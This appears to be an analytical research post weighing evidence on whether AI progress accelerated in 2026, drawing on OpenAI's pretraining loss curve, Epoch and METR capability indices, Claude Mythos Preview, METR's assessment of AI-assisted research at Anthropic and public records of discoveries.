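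The steepness of the break somewhat supports this account. "Effective compute" is the combined effect of more computing power and better methods. Under a standard scaling law, multiplying effective compute by a fixed amount removes a fixed share of the loss that training can still remove, so if effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, loss falls more and more slowly. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow by a factor of at least 3⁷, or about 2,200, each year.

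Neither agents nor new chips seem likely to have caused the break. More likely, effective compute had grown unusually slowly in the base models OpenAI released before 2026, and the company then caught up. Since GPT-3.5, the two fitted lines fall by an average of about 0.045 a year, which is twice the early slope and less than a third of the late one. If catching up explains the whole break, the decline should eventually slow to roughly this average.

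The timing also makes AI assistance a weak explanation for the start of the break. For a model released in February or March 2026, researchers would have settled most of the recipe before the main training run began in 2025, when agents were much less capable. Pachocki says an avalanche of AI-made pretraining advances is possible in 2027, which suggests that most of the effect was still to come. Agents could more easily have contributed to the later models, such as GPT-6.2.

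### Progress that the loss curve misses

Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so we can't compare the levels or slopes directly. A mild speed-up at Anthropic, which had no such plateau, fits a mixture of causes better than a backlog at OpenAI alone.

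In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In Anthropic's data, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities while leaving the loss almost unchanged. A company could therefore make rapid progress that doesn't appear in the loss curve.

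The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to capture more of that progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines this index and three other measures: the length of software tasks that models can complete, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The mathematics index estimates each model's ability θ from the questions it answers correctly. For a question with difficulty *b* and sharpness *a*, the predicted chance of success is

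$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

With *a* = 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. This puts easy and hard tests on one scale, but what counts as an equal step in ability depends on the statistical model, so a doubled slope on such an index doesn't necessarily mean usefulness is growing twice as fast.

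Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early results and checking its predictions of later ones. On three of the four measures, progress had accelerated. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher, which is a jump, and rises two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

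WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those that recent reinforcement learning has emphasized. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

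These capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but Techkoll reports no matching break in either ECI or METR's capability index, MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR builds MCI.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length or correcting mistakes. Benchmarks in ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so using them better can raise scores even when pretraining loss barely changes. The researchers think the balance between these two kinds of progress has varied across OpenAI's models.

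This would explain why the curves bend at different times. But if both kinds of progress raise the index, and the index kept its slope in 2026 while pretraining improved much faster, gains from using output tokens must have slowed at about the same time. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power back to pretraining. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis in an early note that had less review than its full reports.

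### One industry trend or several company trends?

A break in the industry's best score can also come from a change in which company leads. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), the blogger separates the ECI trends of OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Because the doublings happened at different companies, the overall frontier didn't accelerate to four times its original pace.

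People usually attribute OpenAI's speed-up to reasoning models, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much with research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's similar speed-up may have had the same cause and come later because the company scaled up reinforcement learning later. This is a serious alternative to AI-assisted research as an explanation, but both could be true. Reinforcement learning made agents better at research tasks, so it could have raised benchmark scores directly and then sped up later research.

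Company revenue is a clearer example of how combining trends can mislead. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, total growth would have risen toward tenfold even if neither company's growth rate had changed. Revenue could still speed up later progress because it pays for compute.

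### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

The clearest candidate for a jump in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Seven months is far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, but it is long compared with the time between model releases.

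Anthropic's internal version of ECI shows how hard it is to tell a jump from a new slope soon after it happens. Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The old trend of about 15.5 points a year would have taken six months to add eight points, so the jump was about four months. Anthropic estimated the new slope with the break at two different models:

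| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.3 |

Moving the break by one model more than doubles the estimated new slope. With the later break, the new line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so any one-time gain in that model looks like a permanently faster trend.

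Later models make the smaller estimate more plausible. In November, METR published an updated graph of Anthropic's index. The forum writer dprkay (2026) redrew it in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, using a trend of about 29 points a year, and concludes that METR's assessment rules out a jump with no lasting speed-up. However, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. A larger model could explain the jump, and internal use of that model could explain some of the steeper slope, but the graph doesn't identify either cause.

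### How much faster did agents make research?

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analyzed about 11 weeks of the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI assistance. This is the most direct evidence that agents had already sped up research at a frontier company.

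METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

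Small differences in wording matter near such a threshold. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

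Even if AI assistance had doubled the old rate of decline in OpenAI's loss from 0.022 to 0.044 a year, it would account for only about a sixth of the increase to 0.156. The comparison is rough, because the factor of two comes from Anthropic and measures something different from OpenAI's loss. But it suggests that something besides agents caused most of the change in slope, unless agents helped OpenAI's pretraining far more than they helped Anthropic's research.

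Indirect measures of productivity depend heavily on assumptions. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) argues that this implies more than twice the research output per person, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would give twice the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the assumption about the code could easily fail if agents write longer programs for the same job.

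Anthropic's staff survey, which implied a fourfold gain in productivity, is even harder to interpret. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question the employees answered and how long they spent on it. Someone who finishes coding tasks four times as fast may still have to wait just as long for training runs.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better models provide more research labor, more labor produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. A doubling of speed without a severe compute shortage is evidence against the idea that labor makes little difference, although such a shortage could still arise later. Some of the acceleration may also have come from the third link, because reinforcement learning made progress easier. If agents supplied little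 labor, easier progress becomes a more likely explanation for the acceleration.

### The public record of discoveries

If agents had made search much more productive everywhere, public records should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected time series from security, mathematics and algorithms and looked for changes around January 2026. Security had changed the most. Researchers reported 39 vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL by early August, compared with six in all of 2025, and METR confirmed that AI had found at least 18 of them. Mathematics had probably accelerated, but METR had trouble measuring the value of the extra results.

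The number of discoveries is again a poor measure of their size. Reports of severe vulnerabilities grew more slowly than reports of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the second figure may still catch up.

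Algorithmic progress is the closest public counterpart to research on training methods, and it showed no clear acceleration. METR examined seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, an image-classifier speedrun on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the chess program Stockfish and software for scheduling and planning problems. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. An AI system cut the CIFAR-10 record by about 23%, but gains that large weren't unusual in that competition.

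METR found this puzzling, since solutions to these problems can be scored exactly with little effort and language models had already improved individual results. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for better algorithms. AI companies may also keep their best training methods secret, and some restrict their public models' help with frontier AI development. The note covers discoveries only up to August, before the strongest models of late 2026. It is evidence against a broad acceleration at that point, but weaker evidence about research inside the leading companies.

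### What would identify search as the cause?

OpenAI's loss curve compares research before and after the break. In both periods, an outer loop of researchers chose the recipe and gradients trained the weights. Even if agents caused the whole change, the curve would show only that a faster outer loop produces faster progress. It wouldn't establish that search produces larger jumps than gradient training, because neither period shows what gradient training would have achieved without the research around it.

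A company could separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute by training small models with the old and new recipes at several matched amounts of compute. It would need to include some fairly large runs, because some methods help only at scale. It could then retrain with the new recipe minus the changes that agents proposed. This would estimate how much AI ideas contributed directly, but not how much agents helped people test their own ideas sooner.

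To learn about jumps, the company would also need a log of every proposal, including the failures, with its author, resources used and measured gain. The log would show whether agents make many small improvements or occasionally a very large one. A graph with one point per released model can't distinguish these cases because each point combines hundreds of results.

Randomized experiments can measure more directly how much agents help. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With enough participants, this design could show how a better model changes both the average gain and the spread of results.
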